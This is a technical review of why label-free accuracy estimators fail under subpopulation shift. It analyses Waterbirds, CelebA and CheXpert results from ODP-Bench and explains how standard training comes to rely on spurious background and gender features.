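# Why accuracy estimates fail under subpopulation shift and spurious correlations: Waterbirds, CelebA and similar benchmarks

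## Accuracy without labels, and data whose group proportions change

Accuracy estimation, which some researchers call performance prediction, is the task of predicting how often a trained classifier will be right on new, unlabelled data. The classifier learned from one data distribution, the source, and someone wants to apply it to another, the target. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) leave the classifier unchanged and estimate its accuracy on the target using the classifier itself, labelled source examples held out from training (the validation data), and unlabelled target inputs.

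Anyone with labels for the target data can measure accuracy by counting correct predictions. But labels are expensive, and a target that keeps drifting needs new ones repeatedly. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a diagnostic system trained on patients in Beijing and Shanghai that hospitals in Guangzhou might adopt. Those hospitals can collect images from their own patients, but they don't have a confirmed diagnosis for each image to check the system against. A trustworthy accuracy estimate would help them decide whether to use the system on its own, use it alongside a doctor, or not use it. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of estimation methods, mentions that such estimates can also help users choose among ready-made models for an unfamiliar environment.

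An obvious way to estimate accuracy without labels is to use the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the class it predicts. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. If it were calibrated on the target data, its average confidence there would equal its accuracy, and no labels would be needed. Garg and colleagues point out that deep networks calibrated on source data seldom stay calibrated on a new target. When a classifier's average confidence is higher than its accuracy on the same examples, it is over-confident, and using that average as the estimate overstates its accuracy.

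### Two ways to score an estimate

The estimation error is the estimated accuracy minus the true accuracy, in percentage points, so a positive error means the estimate is too high. Garg and colleagues score a method by its mean absolute estimation error over many target datasets, with the model held fixed.

Yu and colleagues turn this round in their benchmark. They hold the target fixed, run the method on many models, and ask whether the estimates put the models in the same order as their true accuracies. Their measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

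ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's rank by estimate and its rank by true accuracy. It runs from 1 (same order) to −1 (exactly reversed).

The two measures can disagree completely. Here is an invented case with five models and two estimators, all accuracies in per cent:

| Model | True accuracy | Estimator P | Estimator Q |
|---|---|---|---|
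| 1 | 41 | 45 | 90 |
| 2 | 43 | 46 | 92 |
| 3 | 44 | 44 | 93 |
| 4 | 46 | 43 | 94 |
| 5 | 48 | 42 | 96 |
| **Mean absolute error** | | 3.2 | 48.6 |
| **Rank correlation ρ** | | −0.9 | 1.0 |

Estimator P is off by only about three points, but anyone who used it to choose a model would pick number 2, the second worst. Estimator Q ranks all five models correctly, but a hospital that relied on its estimates would believe that a classifier that is wrong more than half the time is right nine times in ten. The Guangzhou question therefore needs a small absolute error, while choosing from a pool needs a high ρ, and a good score on one is no evidence about the other.

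Yu and colleagues chose ρ because only a few methods output an accuracy. The rest output a unitless score that is supposed to rise and fall with accuracy, so its error can't be measured in percentage points. Yu and colleagues also considered R², the share of variance that a straight line explains, but rejected it. R² doesn't show whether scores rise or fall with accuracy. On the paintings in PACS, an image dataset with four visual styles, one method had an R² of 0.88 but a ρ of −0.91, because its scores fell roughly linearly as accuracy rose. A few very bad models can also inflate R². In another case, R² was 0.91 and ρ was only 0.48.

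### Groups and their shares

This section covers target data that differs from the source data in who or what it contains, and in what proportions. Targets can also differ in other ways, such as when images are blurred, noisy or taken with another camera.

Training data often contain a spurious attribute, a feature that correlates with the label but doesn't define it. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) cites networks that learned to recognise pneumonia partly from hospital-specific marks on X-rays, and then performed poorly on scans without the marks. A group is the set of all examples that share a class label and a value of the spurious attribute, so two classes and two attribute values give four groups. A minority group is one that is rare in training, and here it is usually one in which the attribute points to the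 wrong label.

Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of the groups while each group itself stays the same. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write it as two mixtures:

P_source = Σ α_g P_g and P_target = Σ β_g P_g.

The sums run over the groups g. P_g is the distribution of examples inside a group, and the shares α_g and β_g each add up to one. Because P_g is the same on both sides, a fixed classifier has the same accuracy A_g within group g wherever it meets that group. Its accuracy on the target is then just a weighted average:

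target accuracy = Σ β_g A_g.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained an image network to tell blond from non-blond celebrities. They used empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard procedure, which minimises the average loss over the training examples and tends to produce a classifier that relies on the spurious attribute. The network was right on 94.8% of test faces overall but on only 41.1% of blond men. Blond men make up less than 1% of the test set, so accuracy on everybody else is about 95.3%. If blond men made up half of the target data and the other groups kept their relative proportions, the formula would give an overall accuracy of 68.2%, even though neither the classifier nor the data within each group had changed. This figure is calculated from their results; they did not run such a test.

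Target accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies on each group, so it is never lower than accuracy on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues use this to reduce all possible mixtures to a single case, a target made up entirely of that group. Yu and colleagues use the same extreme case in their benchmark, with the group fixed in advance from earlier experiments. Most estimation methods do badly on it.

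### How Waterbirds and CelebA came about

Two image datasets recur throughout this research, and Sagawa and colleagues set up both tasks in the form that others still use.

Each Waterbirds image shows a bird cut from one photograph and pasted onto another. The birds come from the CUB dataset, which supplies the species and a pixel-level outline for every bird. Seabirds (albatrosses, gulls, pelicans, puffins, terns and so on) and waterfowl such as mallards and grebes count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. The backgrounds come from the Places dataset, with oceans and natural lakes for water and bamboo and broadleaf forests for land. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have a water background and 95% of landbirds have a land background. The background is therefore the spurious attribute, and the experimenters control how strongly it correlates with the label.

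The CelebA benchmark uses unedited photographs from a large collection of celebrity faces with attribute annotations. The label is whether the person is annotated as having blond hair, the spurious attribute is the male/female annotation, and the correlation between them is the one already present in the collection. The benchmark keeps the official training, validation and test splits.

Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, give the counts for all the splits:

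| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

The benchmark's two targets are the 642 waterbirds on land and the 180 blond men in the last column. With so few images, even the "true" accuracy is slightly uncertain. For one ERM classifier that got 47.8% of the blond men right, Sagawa and colleagues reported a standard deviation of 3.7 points. For waterbirds on land, it was 1.9 points.

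The Waterbirds validation set has different group proportions from its training set, while the CelebA validation set closely matches its own, and this affects every method tuned on them. In Waterbirds, half of the validation landbirds stand on water and half of the validation waterbirds stand on land. Luo and colleagues call this split approximately group-balanced, but the balance is only between backgrounds within each class, and landbirds still outnumber waterbirds by seven to two. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds deliberately, because a validation set with the training proportions would have contained too few waterbirds on land to measure anything. They warn that a validation set in ordinary practice would be as skewed as the training set, and they weight the groups back to the training proportions when they report average test accuracy for Waterbirds. Waterbirds on land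 make up 1.2% of the training data and 11.1% of the validation data, so an estimator that sets a threshold on this "source" sample does so with the minority group at about ten times its training frequency. In CelebA, blond men make up 0.9% of both the training and validation faces.

CelebA and Waterbirds also differ in their base rates. Most women in CelebA are not blond. In the training set, 24% of women and 2% of men are blond, so the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for everyone, which is right 85% of the time. The background in Waterbirds is far more informative. Guessing landbird in the forest and waterbird at the lake is right on 95% of the training images. In CelebA, both a blond man's gender and the rarity of blond hair in the data can therefore push a classifier toward "not blond", and it takes some care to tell which caused a given error.

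### Why this is neither covariate shift nor label shift

Much of the theory of distribution shift concerns two simpler cases. Under covariate shift, the frequencies of inputs change, but the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays fixed, and every kind of input in the target also occurs in the source. Under label shift, the frequencies of classes change, but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays fixed. Garg and colleagues show how either assumption makes it possible, in principle, to estimate accuracy on the target. One reweights the classifier's errors on labelled source data by p_target(x)/p_source(x) under covariate shift, or by p_target(y)/p_source(y) under label shift.

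Subpopulation shift generally breaks both assumptions. Label shift fails because the mix of groups within a class changes: 5% of the training waterbirds are on land, against 100% in the benchmark's target. Covariate shift fails because p(y|x) can depend on how common each group is, even when the images within each group are distributed as before. For example, the bird in front of the bamboo is small and blurred, and its shape would be equally likely for a waterbird on land and for a landbird on land. The probability that it is a waterbird therefore depends only on the relative sizes of those two groups. With the training counts, that probability is 56/(56 + 3,498), or 1.6%. For the same picture, it is 642/(642 + 2,255), or 22%, in the test set as a whole, and 100% in a target made up of waterbirds on land.

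If every image fully determined its label, p(y|x) would always be 0 or 1, and the shift would formally count as covariate shift. Correcting for it would still be hard. Each image's weight would be the ratio of its group's target share to its source share, and finding that weight requires telling a waterbird in the forest from a landbird in the forest, which the classifier fails to do.

Yang and colleagues give the general form of the blurred-bird calculation. They treat an image as a set of core features, which really do determine the class, plus an attribute a, and use Bayes' theorem to split the label's probability into three factors:

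P(y|x) = [P(core|y) / P(core)] · [P(a|y, core) / P(a|core)] · P(y).

They take the first factor as stable. The second depends on how the attribute is distributed across classes and the third on how common the class is, so a change in group shares can move both. The counts above allow a rough comparison of these two factors, assuming that the attribute carries no further information about the core features once the class is known. For a bird on land in the Waterbirds training set, the background multiplies the odds against "waterbird" by about 19, and the rarity of waterbirds multiplies them by another 3.3. For a man in CelebA, gender multiplies the odds against "blond" by 8.4 and the base rate multiplies them by 5.7, so the base rate has nearly as large an effect as the correlation. For a woman, gender raises the odds of "blond" by a factor of 1.8, but the base rate outweighs this by lowering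 them by a factor of 5.7.

The same framework yields four kinds of subpopulation shift. In a spurious correlation, the attribute is correlated with the label in training but not at test time. In attribute imbalance and class imbalance, some attribute values or some classes are rare in training. In attribute generalisation, the target contains attribute values that were absent from training. Yang and colleagues place Waterbirds in the first three categories and CelebA under spurious correlation and class imbalance. The last kind can cause confusion because Garg and colleagues call it "novel subpopulations" when they test their method on targets with new subtypes of a known class. In Waterbirds and CelebA, by contrast, every group is present in training, though the smallest has only 56 pictures.

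### What no method can do without assumptions

Assuming either covariate shift or label shift makes it possible to estimate target accuracy. Garg and colleagues prove that no method can do so in general without some assumption about the shift or the classifier. Without one, target accuracy is identifiable if and only if the source distribution of inputs and labels, together with the target distribution of inputs, determines the target's label probabilities p_target(y|x). The limit isn't due to small samples, because the proof assumes that both distributions are known completely.

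The "if" part is immediate, because anyone who knows the label probabilities can compute any classifier's accuracy. For the other part, suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and two different sets of label probabilities, p and p′, both fit everything available to the estimator. One can construct a classifier that predicts class 0 wherever p makes class 1 more likely than p′ does, and class 1 wherever p makes it less likely. Wherever p and p′ differ, this classifier is more likely to be wrong under p, so its overall accuracy is lower under p than under p′. The available data are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can determine whether p or p′ is correct. Therefore no single method works for all kinds of shift, and every estimator relies on some assumption, stated or not, about how the target arose.

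Their example uses a single number x as the input. In the source, classes 0 and 1 follow normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂, both with variance 1, and make up shares α and 1 − α of the data. The target inputs follow a mixture of the same two distributions, with shares β and 1 − β. Exactly the same target inputs could result from label shift, where class 0's share changes from α to β, or from covariate shift, where the distribution of x changes but each value of x keeps its old label probabilities.

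In an example with values that are not from the paper, the means are −1 and 1, the classes have equal shares in the source, and the curve around −1 shrinks to 20% of the target. A classifier that answers "class 1" only when x is above 1 is right 73.9% of the time on the source. On the target, it is right 59.5% of the time under label shift and 70.5% under covariate shift, so a method that is exactly correct under one assumption is off by 11 percentage points under the other.

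Garg and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that the two answers differ for every classifier. With equal source shares and a cut at the midpoint, x = 0, both explanations give an accuracy of 84.1%, whatever the target shares. The theorem still holds because it concerns estimation for an arbitrary classifier, so one classifier for which the answers differ is enough. But a method can look sound when tested on a classifier for which the answers happen to agree, then fail on another.

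Subpopulation shift is an assumption of the kind the theorem requires, and with the right data it can be enough. If every source example has a group label, the four groups can be treated as four classes under label shift. Garg and colleagues cite a result that recovers class shares from unlabelled target inputs, provided that no class's distribution is a mixture of the others. They do not apply it to groups, but doing so would recover the shares β_g, and the accuracies A_g can be measured on the source data. The estimators in the benchmark of Yu and colleagues get class labels but no group labels, and many of them use the target data only through the outputs of the classifier being evaluated. If that classifier relies on the background, its outputs on unlabelled forest photographs are much the same whether ordinary landbirds have become more common or waterbirds on land have taken over, even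 though its accuracy rises in the first case and collapses in the second.

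## Ten estimation methods tested on the worst groups

For years, researchers tested accuracy estimation mostly on variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of labelled photographs, and seldom on datasets made for studying subpopulation shift. Yu and colleagues included such datasets in ODP-Bench, presented at the International Conference on Computer Vision in October 2025. It covers ten estimation methods, 1,444 trained models and 29 target datasets. Three of the targets involve subpopulation shift: Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. On average, the ten methods scored lower on these three than on any of the other 26.

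Yu and colleagues call a method "effective" on a target when Spearman's ρ over the pool of models exceeds 0.7. Several earlier papers computed ρ only among models that shared an architecture, and often got more than 0.95. ODP-Bench mixes architectures, which is harder and closer to the choice a user faces. It leaves out methods that need additional model training. The ten that remain are:

- Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a confidence threshold on the validation data and takes the share of target images above it as the estimated accuracy.
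- Difference of confidences (DoC) compares average confidence on the target with average confidence on the validation data.
- Nuclear norm condenses the matrix of predicted probabilities into one number, which is large when predictions are confident and spread over the classes.
- MaNo, short for matrix norm, takes a different norm (L_p) of the prediction matrix.
- Neighbourhood invariance (NI) measures how often the predicted class stays the same when the image is slightly altered.
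- The dispersion score sorts target images by predicted class and measures how far each class's centre lies from the overall centre in the network's internal features.
- Meta-distribution energy (MDE) averages an energy over the target images, a quantity borrowed from physics that is low where probability is high.
- Agreement uses the rate at which different models give the same answer, which on many datasets moves in line with their accuracy.
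- Confidence optimal transport (COT) measures the distance between the predicted labels on the target and the true labels in the validation data.
- COTT is COT with a threshold on the individual transport costs.

### The scores

The table gives ρ for every method on the three worst groups and, for contrast, on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with artificial noise, blur and similar damage.

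| Method | CIFAR-10-C | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.951 | 0.219 | 0.392 | 0.052 |
| DoC | 0.884 | 0.825 | 0.369 | −0.752 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.934 | 0.449 | 0.498 | 0.327 |
| MaNo | 0.836 | 0.149 | 0.463 | −0.472 |
| NI | 0.818 | −0.194 | 0.027 | −0.786 |
| Dispersion score | 0.903 | 0.475 | 0.602 | 0.782 |
| MDE | −0.832 | 0.037 | −0.350 | 0.535 |
| Agreement | 0.991 | 0.473 | 0.162 | −0.530 |
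| COT | 0.980 | −0.960 | −0.922 | −0.786 |
| COTT | 0.990 | −0.883 | −0.825 | −0.853 |
| Average | 0.746 | 0.059 | 0.042 | −0.248 |
| Number effective | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only two of the thirty worst-group entries pass 0.7: DoC on Waterbirds (0.825) and the dispersion score on CheXpert (0.782). But DoC drops to −0.752 on CheXpert, and the dispersion score, though positive on all three image datasets, drops to −0.850 on CivilComments, a collection of online comments. Yu and colleagues name ATC, NI, agreement and COTT as the best methods over the whole benchmark, but none of the four reaches 0.5 on any of the worst groups.

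At −0.960 and −0.922, COT ranks the models almost exactly in reverse, so the network with the highest estimated accuracy on waterbirds in the forest is likely to be one of the worst. On the 26 other targets, COT never falls below −0.35. The reversal happens because the target contains only one class. COT counts departures from the validation data's class mix as errors, and on such a target a correct classifier departs furthest. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that COT and COTT assume only a small change in class frequencies and that the comparison may be unfair to them. They included both to find out where the methods stop working. Reversing COT's ranking would give the best result in the Waterbirds column, but that would require knowing in advance that the target is a single-class group.

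More methods are effective on CIFAR-10-C than on similar benchmarks. On ImageNet-C, which damages larger photographs in similar ways, four methods are effective at the highest severity, and only two are on a smaller version of it. As on CelebA, no method is effective on two sets of wildlife photographs in which the target comes from new camera locations.

Estimation methods can also work when the background changes. Nine methods are effective on NICO++, a set of photographs in which the target has backgrounds that were missing from training. Yu and colleagues suggest that the shift in NICO++ mostly changes which images occur and has little effect on the probability of a label given the image. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the background predicts the label in training but predicts the wrong label for every image in the target.

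### The energy score and the average column

MDE has a negative ρ on 23 of the 29 targets, including its strongest results of −0.888 on a set of cell images, −0.832 on CIFAR-10-C and −0.777 on NICO++. The earlier example from the PACS paintings also used MDE. Its scores tend to fall as accuracy rises, presumably because low energy corresponds to high probability, so anyone using it would treat a low score as a sign of high accuracy. Its −0.350 on CelebA is therefore a weak success, while its 0.535 on CheXpert is a correlation in the wrong direction. This doesn't explain COT's negative entries, because COT has the right sign almost everywhere else.

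Yu and colleagues leave MDE out of their summary chart, but they include it with its sign unchanged in each dataset's average and in the count of effective methods. Reversing its sign raises the CIFAR-10-C average from 0.746 to 0.912 and the number of effective methods on that dataset from nine to ten. The CelebA average rises to 0.112, the Waterbirds average barely changes, and the CheXpert average falls to −0.355. The gap between average results on damaged photographs and on worst groups is therefore wider than in the published averages.

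The mean scores on Waterbirds and CelebA are near zero because two nearly perfect reversals offset a number of modest positive scores, not because all ten methods are uninformative. Without MDE, COT and COTT, the remaining seven methods average 0.34 on Waterbirds and 0.36 on CelebA. They average −0.20 on CheXpert, where several methods besides COT have negative scores.

### Over-confidence as the explanation

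Yu and colleagues suggest that over-confidence in certain groups may cause the failures. A network trained by ERM learns to associate blond hair with women, and then confidently classifies blond men as not blond. Most of the ten methods treat confident or stable predictions as a sign of accuracy, so they would overestimate the accuracy of such a network.

That explains why an estimate would be too high, but ρ depends only on how the models are ranked. If every model's estimate were 40 points too high, ρ would still be 1. Over-confidence lowers ρ only when it differs between models, and makes ρ negative only when less accurate models tend to have higher estimates. For example, a network that gets 60% of the blond men right with an average confidence of 85% would get a lower estimate than one that gets 30% right with an average confidence of 93%. This is plausible because a network that relies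 more on gender should be wrong more often and more confident. But Yu and colleagues do not report confidence on the three worst groups, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

On PACS, the rankings by ATC, NI and COTT improve when networks start from MoCo or CLIP weights instead of those learned from ImageNet labels. MoCo learns by matching altered copies of the same image, and CLIP by matching images with captions. Neither trains directly on class labels, and Yu and colleagues think this makes the networks less over-confident. The improvement fits their over-confidence explanation, although PACS has no strong spurious correlation of the Waterbirds kind. Their calibration measurements fit it less well. Calibration is much worse on the set of cell images than on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, toys and other renditions, yet agreement ranks models better on the cells (0.979 against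 0.926). Over-confidence also can't by itself explain why ATC and DoC, which both use only confidence, score 0.219 and 0.825 on the same Waterbirds photographs.

### Targets with only one class

Each of the three targets is a single group, so all of its images have the same correct label. Accuracy on the Waterbirds target is the share of the 642 photographs that a network labels "waterbird". Between source and target, the background stops matching the label, and the share of waterbirds rises from 23% of the training data to 100%. In CelebA, the share of blond people rises from 15% to 100%. We can't tell from a low ρ whether the change in background or the change in label shares caused it.

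Some methods were never meant for targets with only one class. The nuclear norm score, for example, is higher when predictions are spread over the classes, but a perfect classifier would put every image in these targets in one class. Elsewhere in the paper, when Yu and colleagues test methods on one PACS category at a time, they use only ATC, DoC, NI, MaNo and agreement, which they say don't need several classes in the target. By that standard, half of the entries in the three worst-group columns, including the dispersion score's 0.782, come from methods applied outside their intended range.

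Few users will have a target made up entirely of blond men. More often, the minority group's share grows from 1% to perhaps 10% or 30%. A classifier's accuracy on such a mixture can be calculated from its accuracy on each group, but ρ can't be calculated from the ρ for each group. The ranking of 30 models on a mixture depends on their accuracy across all the groups, so a method that reverses the ranking on one group might still rank the models correctly on the mixture. ODP-Bench has no results for intermediate mixtures of these datasets.

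CheXpert is harder to interpret than the other two because it isn't clear who is in its target. Yu and colleagues describe the task as judging from an X-ray whether a patient is ill, with race and sex as the spurious attributes, and the target as 661 images of ill women. Their training and validation sets are exactly the same size as those in Yang and colleagues' version of CheXpert, where the positive label is "No Finding", meaning the patient is healthy. That version's test set has 33,419 images, and one class outnumbers the other by about nine to one. If most patients are ill, there should be thousands of ill women. Even if ill patients were the rarer class, 661 images would be only about a fifth of that class. Reading the label the wrong way round or restricting the target to one racial group could produce so small a number, but Yu and colleagues mention neither.

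The correlation in CheXpert is also very weak. Yang and colleagues measure the association between attribute and label with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). It is 0.87 for Waterbirds, 0.31 for CelebA and 0.03 for CheXpert, so they classify CheXpert under attribute imbalance and class imbalance, not spurious correlation. Yu and colleagues attribute the failures on all three datasets to strong spurious correlations, but the lowest average is on CheXpert, where the large class imbalance is a more likely cause.

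### Thirty models of six kinds

Yu and colleagues trained 30 models for each of the three datasets. They used two architectures, ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer). Each architecture started from three sets of weights, pretrained with ImageNet labels, MoCo and CLIP. They trained each of the six combinations with five random seeds.

Results from five seeds of the same network are too similar to count as five independent tests of a method. Yang and colleagues trained comparable networks by ERM and found large differences between combinations of architecture and pretraining. On waterbirds on land, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet labels got 67.0% right, a vision transformer pretrained on the same labels got 49.4%, and one pretrained with CLIP got 26.5%. Seeds differed much less. In the main ResNet-50 runs, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy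 across three seeds was 4.7 points on Waterbirds and 0.8 points on CelebA.

The consequences can be worked out for the extreme case, though this calculation is not in the paper. Suppose that the five seeds of each combination always occupy neighbouring ranks, both by accuracy and by estimate, and that a method orders them at random within each block of five. On average,

ρ over 30 models = 0.973 × ρ over the 6 combinations.

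A method that ranks the six combinations correctly but has no information about the seeds would then score 0.973, so the benchmark tests whether a method can rank the combinations.

Six items can be ordered in only 720 ways, so a method can do well by luck. In 37 of those orders, ρ is at least 0.771, which is at least 0.75 after multiplying by 0.973 and so counts as effective. Another 12 orders come out at about 0.695, just below the threshold, and some of those would also pass, depending on the seeds. A method with no information therefore has a 5% to 7% chance of being called effective. Across thirty entries, that gives an expected 1.5 to 2 passes by luck, and the benchmark had two.

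Strong reversals are much too common to be luck. Eight of the thirty entries are below −0.7, and luck would again produce about two. Six of those eight come from COT and COTT, which are closely related, so they aren't six independent results. But both methods reverse the order on all three datasets, and a random order of six combinations would give a score as extreme as COT's −0.960 on Waterbirds only about once in 700 tries. The evidence that COT reverses the order on these targets is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that DoC or the dispersion score works.

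The number of independent models is somewhere between 6 and 30. Even with 30, the approximate 95% intervals are wide: 0.65 to 0.92 for DoC's 0.825 on Waterbirds, and 0.30 to 0.80 for the dispersion score's 0.602 on CelebA. DoC's result counts as effective and the dispersion score's does not, but the data are barely enough to tell them apart. Scores on other targets are based on more data. CIFAR-10-C has 57 models of 19 architectures, and the PACS score is an average over several choices of source and target.

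The true accuracies are uncertain too. Near 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 3.7 points for the 180 faces and about 2 points for the 642 waterbirds and the 661 X-rays. Since all the networks classify the same faces, part of this error cancels when one compares two networks. If two equally good networks disagree on a fifth of the blond men, the standard error of their difference is 3.3 points, and if they disagree on a twentieth, it is 1.7 points. Each face counts for 0.56 points, so a spread of 0.8 points between seeds is one or two faces, and the order of the seeds is almost useless for predicting how the networks would do on other blond men. Such noise normally pulls a correlation toward zero, so it may have weakened some of the modest positive scores on CelebA, but it is a poor explanation for −0.922.

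### What a high ρ would leave open

DoC's 0.825 on Waterbirds measures only how well its estimates are ordered, so they could be off by two points or forty. Yu and colleagues point out that one can measure the error directly for methods that output an accuracy, but their main results don't include it, even for ATC, which is such a method. The table therefore isn't enough to decide whether to use a particular classifier.

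ρ is more relevant to someone choosing a model from a pool, but it gives the bottom of the ranking the same weight as the top. In an appendix, Yu and colleagues try two measures restricted to the models a method ranks highest. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a strong network got them wrong, MaNo had a ρ of only 0.417, yet 82% of the models it placed in the top tenth belonged there. On one NICO++ target, ATC had a ρ of 0.952 over all models but only 0.455 among the ten it ranked highest. Yu and colleagues recommend such measures for future work but report none for the worst groups.

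The pool is also narrow, because all 30 models were trained with ERM. Yang and colleagues found much larger gains from changing the training method. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0% for waterbirds on land and from 41.7% to 75.8% for CheXpert's worst group. A user worried about minority groups would want an estimator that can pick out the retrained network. Yu and colleagues tested four alternative training methods, which raised the average ρ slightly (from 0.553 to between 0.569 and 0.620), but only on PACS.

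The validation data also matter, because DoC, ATC, COT and COTT use them in their calculations. Yu and colleagues state that validation data usually follow the training distribution, but their Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images, the same size as the standard split, which has balanced backgrounds. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) replaced this split with one that matched the training data, because a validation set that resembles the test set reveals information about it. DoC succeeded only on Waterbirds. On CelebA, where the validation faces are as skewed as the training faces, it scored 0.369. The two datasets differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to the validation split, but it would be easy to repeat the Waterbirds test with a skewed split.

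Newer methods have mostly been tested on other data. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trains an estimator on the records of many earlier models and measures its mean absolute error on a collection of shifted datasets built for the paper. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the classifier's predictions with those of CLIP and uses the result in place of the missing labels. Its ten test datasets include new subtypes of known classes but none of the three worst groups. The method has the lowest mean absolute error, 6.53 points, followed by COTT at 6.72. In ODP-Bench, however, COTT ranks models in nearly the reverse of their true order on all three worst groups.

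## How standard training produces confident errors on minority groups

The background alone correctly classifies 95% of the Waterbirds training images, so relying on it removes most of the average loss that ERM minimises. Backgrounds are also easy to fit. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a "simplicity bias" in deep networks: when several features predict the label, training tends to favour simple ones, such as background textures and colour casts, over more complex ones.

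If a network starts out with the simple feature, most of its early errors should be exceptions to the correlation. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, turn this into a formula. Suppose the attribute fits the label in a share ρ of the training data, and the network's early predictions follow the attribute except in a small share ε of cases. By Bayes' theorem, the share of minority examples among the errors is

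(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

For ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, minority examples make up 72% of the errors, although they are only 5% of the data. This assumes that the network follows the attribute, and their experiments fit that assumption fairly well. They trained separate branches of a network for images that a first classifier got right and wrong. The branches for the images it got wrong received 82% of landbirds on water, 74% of waterbirds on land and 73% of blond men. They also received 29% of non-blond women, so an early error on CelebA is a less specific sign of a minority example.

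### The first steps of training

A waterbird's shape is enough to identify it, so it isn't obvious why a classifier would use the background. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that the usual explanations assume either that the true feature is only partly informative or that it is harder to learn than the spurious one. They designed tasks where neither assumption holds, and classifiers trained with ERM still used the spurious feature. They traced this to two properties of the training data, which they call statistical skew and geometric skew.

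Their simplest task has two features and a linear classifier,

h = w_bird · x_bird + w_bg · x_bg,

which predicts "waterbird" when h is positive and "landbird" when it is negative. The label y is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. The bird feature always equals y. The background feature equals yB with probability p and −yB with probability 1 − p, where B is the strength of the background signal. All the data then lie on four points, one for each group.

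On these four points, the classifier that separates the classes by the widest margin gives the background no weight, however strong the correlation. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, converges to that classifier if it runs forever. In practice it stops, and what matters is where the weights are by then. At the start every example has the same loss, so the first step moves the weights in proportion to the average of y times each feature. That average is 1 for the bird and

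pB − (1 − p)B = (2p − 1)B

for the background. With p = 0.95 and B = 1, the background gets 90% as much weight as the bird in the first step. This is the statistical skew, and it comes from the group sizes alone.

Later steps correct it very slowly, because the gradients shrink as the loss falls. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the background's share of the output, relative to the bird's, declines only as 1/ln t, where t is training time, and more slowly for stronger correlations. Their upper bound is proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)) / ln t. For B = 1 and an exponential loss, the equations have an exact solution, which is a separate derivation from theirs:

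w_bg(t) = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt) / (1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

w_bird(t) = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt)(1 + 2(1 − p)t)].

At p = 0.95, the ratio of background weight to bird weight is 0.84 at t = 1, 0.62 at t = 10, 0.37 at t = 100 and 0.18 at t = 10,000. The ratio falls only because the bird weight keeps growing slowly. The background weight rises to ½ ln 19, about 1.47, and stays there.

With B = 1, the model still classifies the exceptions correctly, because the bird always affects the output slightly more than the background does. A slightly stronger background can reverse this. After the first training step, the output for an exception, signed so that positive means correct, is proportional to 1 − (2p − 1)B². At p = 0.95, this is negative once B exceeds about 1.05, so the model misclassifies every waterbird on land at that point in training.

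To test whether the same thing happens in real networks, Nagarajan and colleagues created data with a statistical skew and nothing else. They made two copies of a set of images, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a feature that contradicted it. They then duplicated the first copy until it outnumbered the second by ten to one. Duplicates add no new points to separate, so the data differed from the control set only in group sizes. Networks trained on the duplicated data were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature at test time than networks trained on the control set. The result held for a fully connected network on handwritten digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

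### Memorising the exceptions

As training continues, the loss on the 95% of matching images becomes small, and most of the remaining loss comes from the exceptions. A large network can reduce it by no longer relying on the background, or by still relying on it and fitting each exception separately. Geometric skew explains why training can favor the second solution.

Cost here means the norm (length) of the weight vector needed to put every training example on the correct side by a margin of at least 1. Nagarajan and colleagues found that on digits and on CIFAR-10 this norm grows with the number of examples. They don't know why, but suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult cases. Let w_all be the shortest vector that separates all the examples using only the true features, and w_min the shortest one that separates only the exceptions. Because the exceptions are few,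 w_min is much shorter. A classifier that handles the majority by the background and adds w_min for the exceptions therefore needs smaller weights than one that uses w_all. With r = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ and B = 1, they prove that the widest-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_bg ≤ 1/r − 1.

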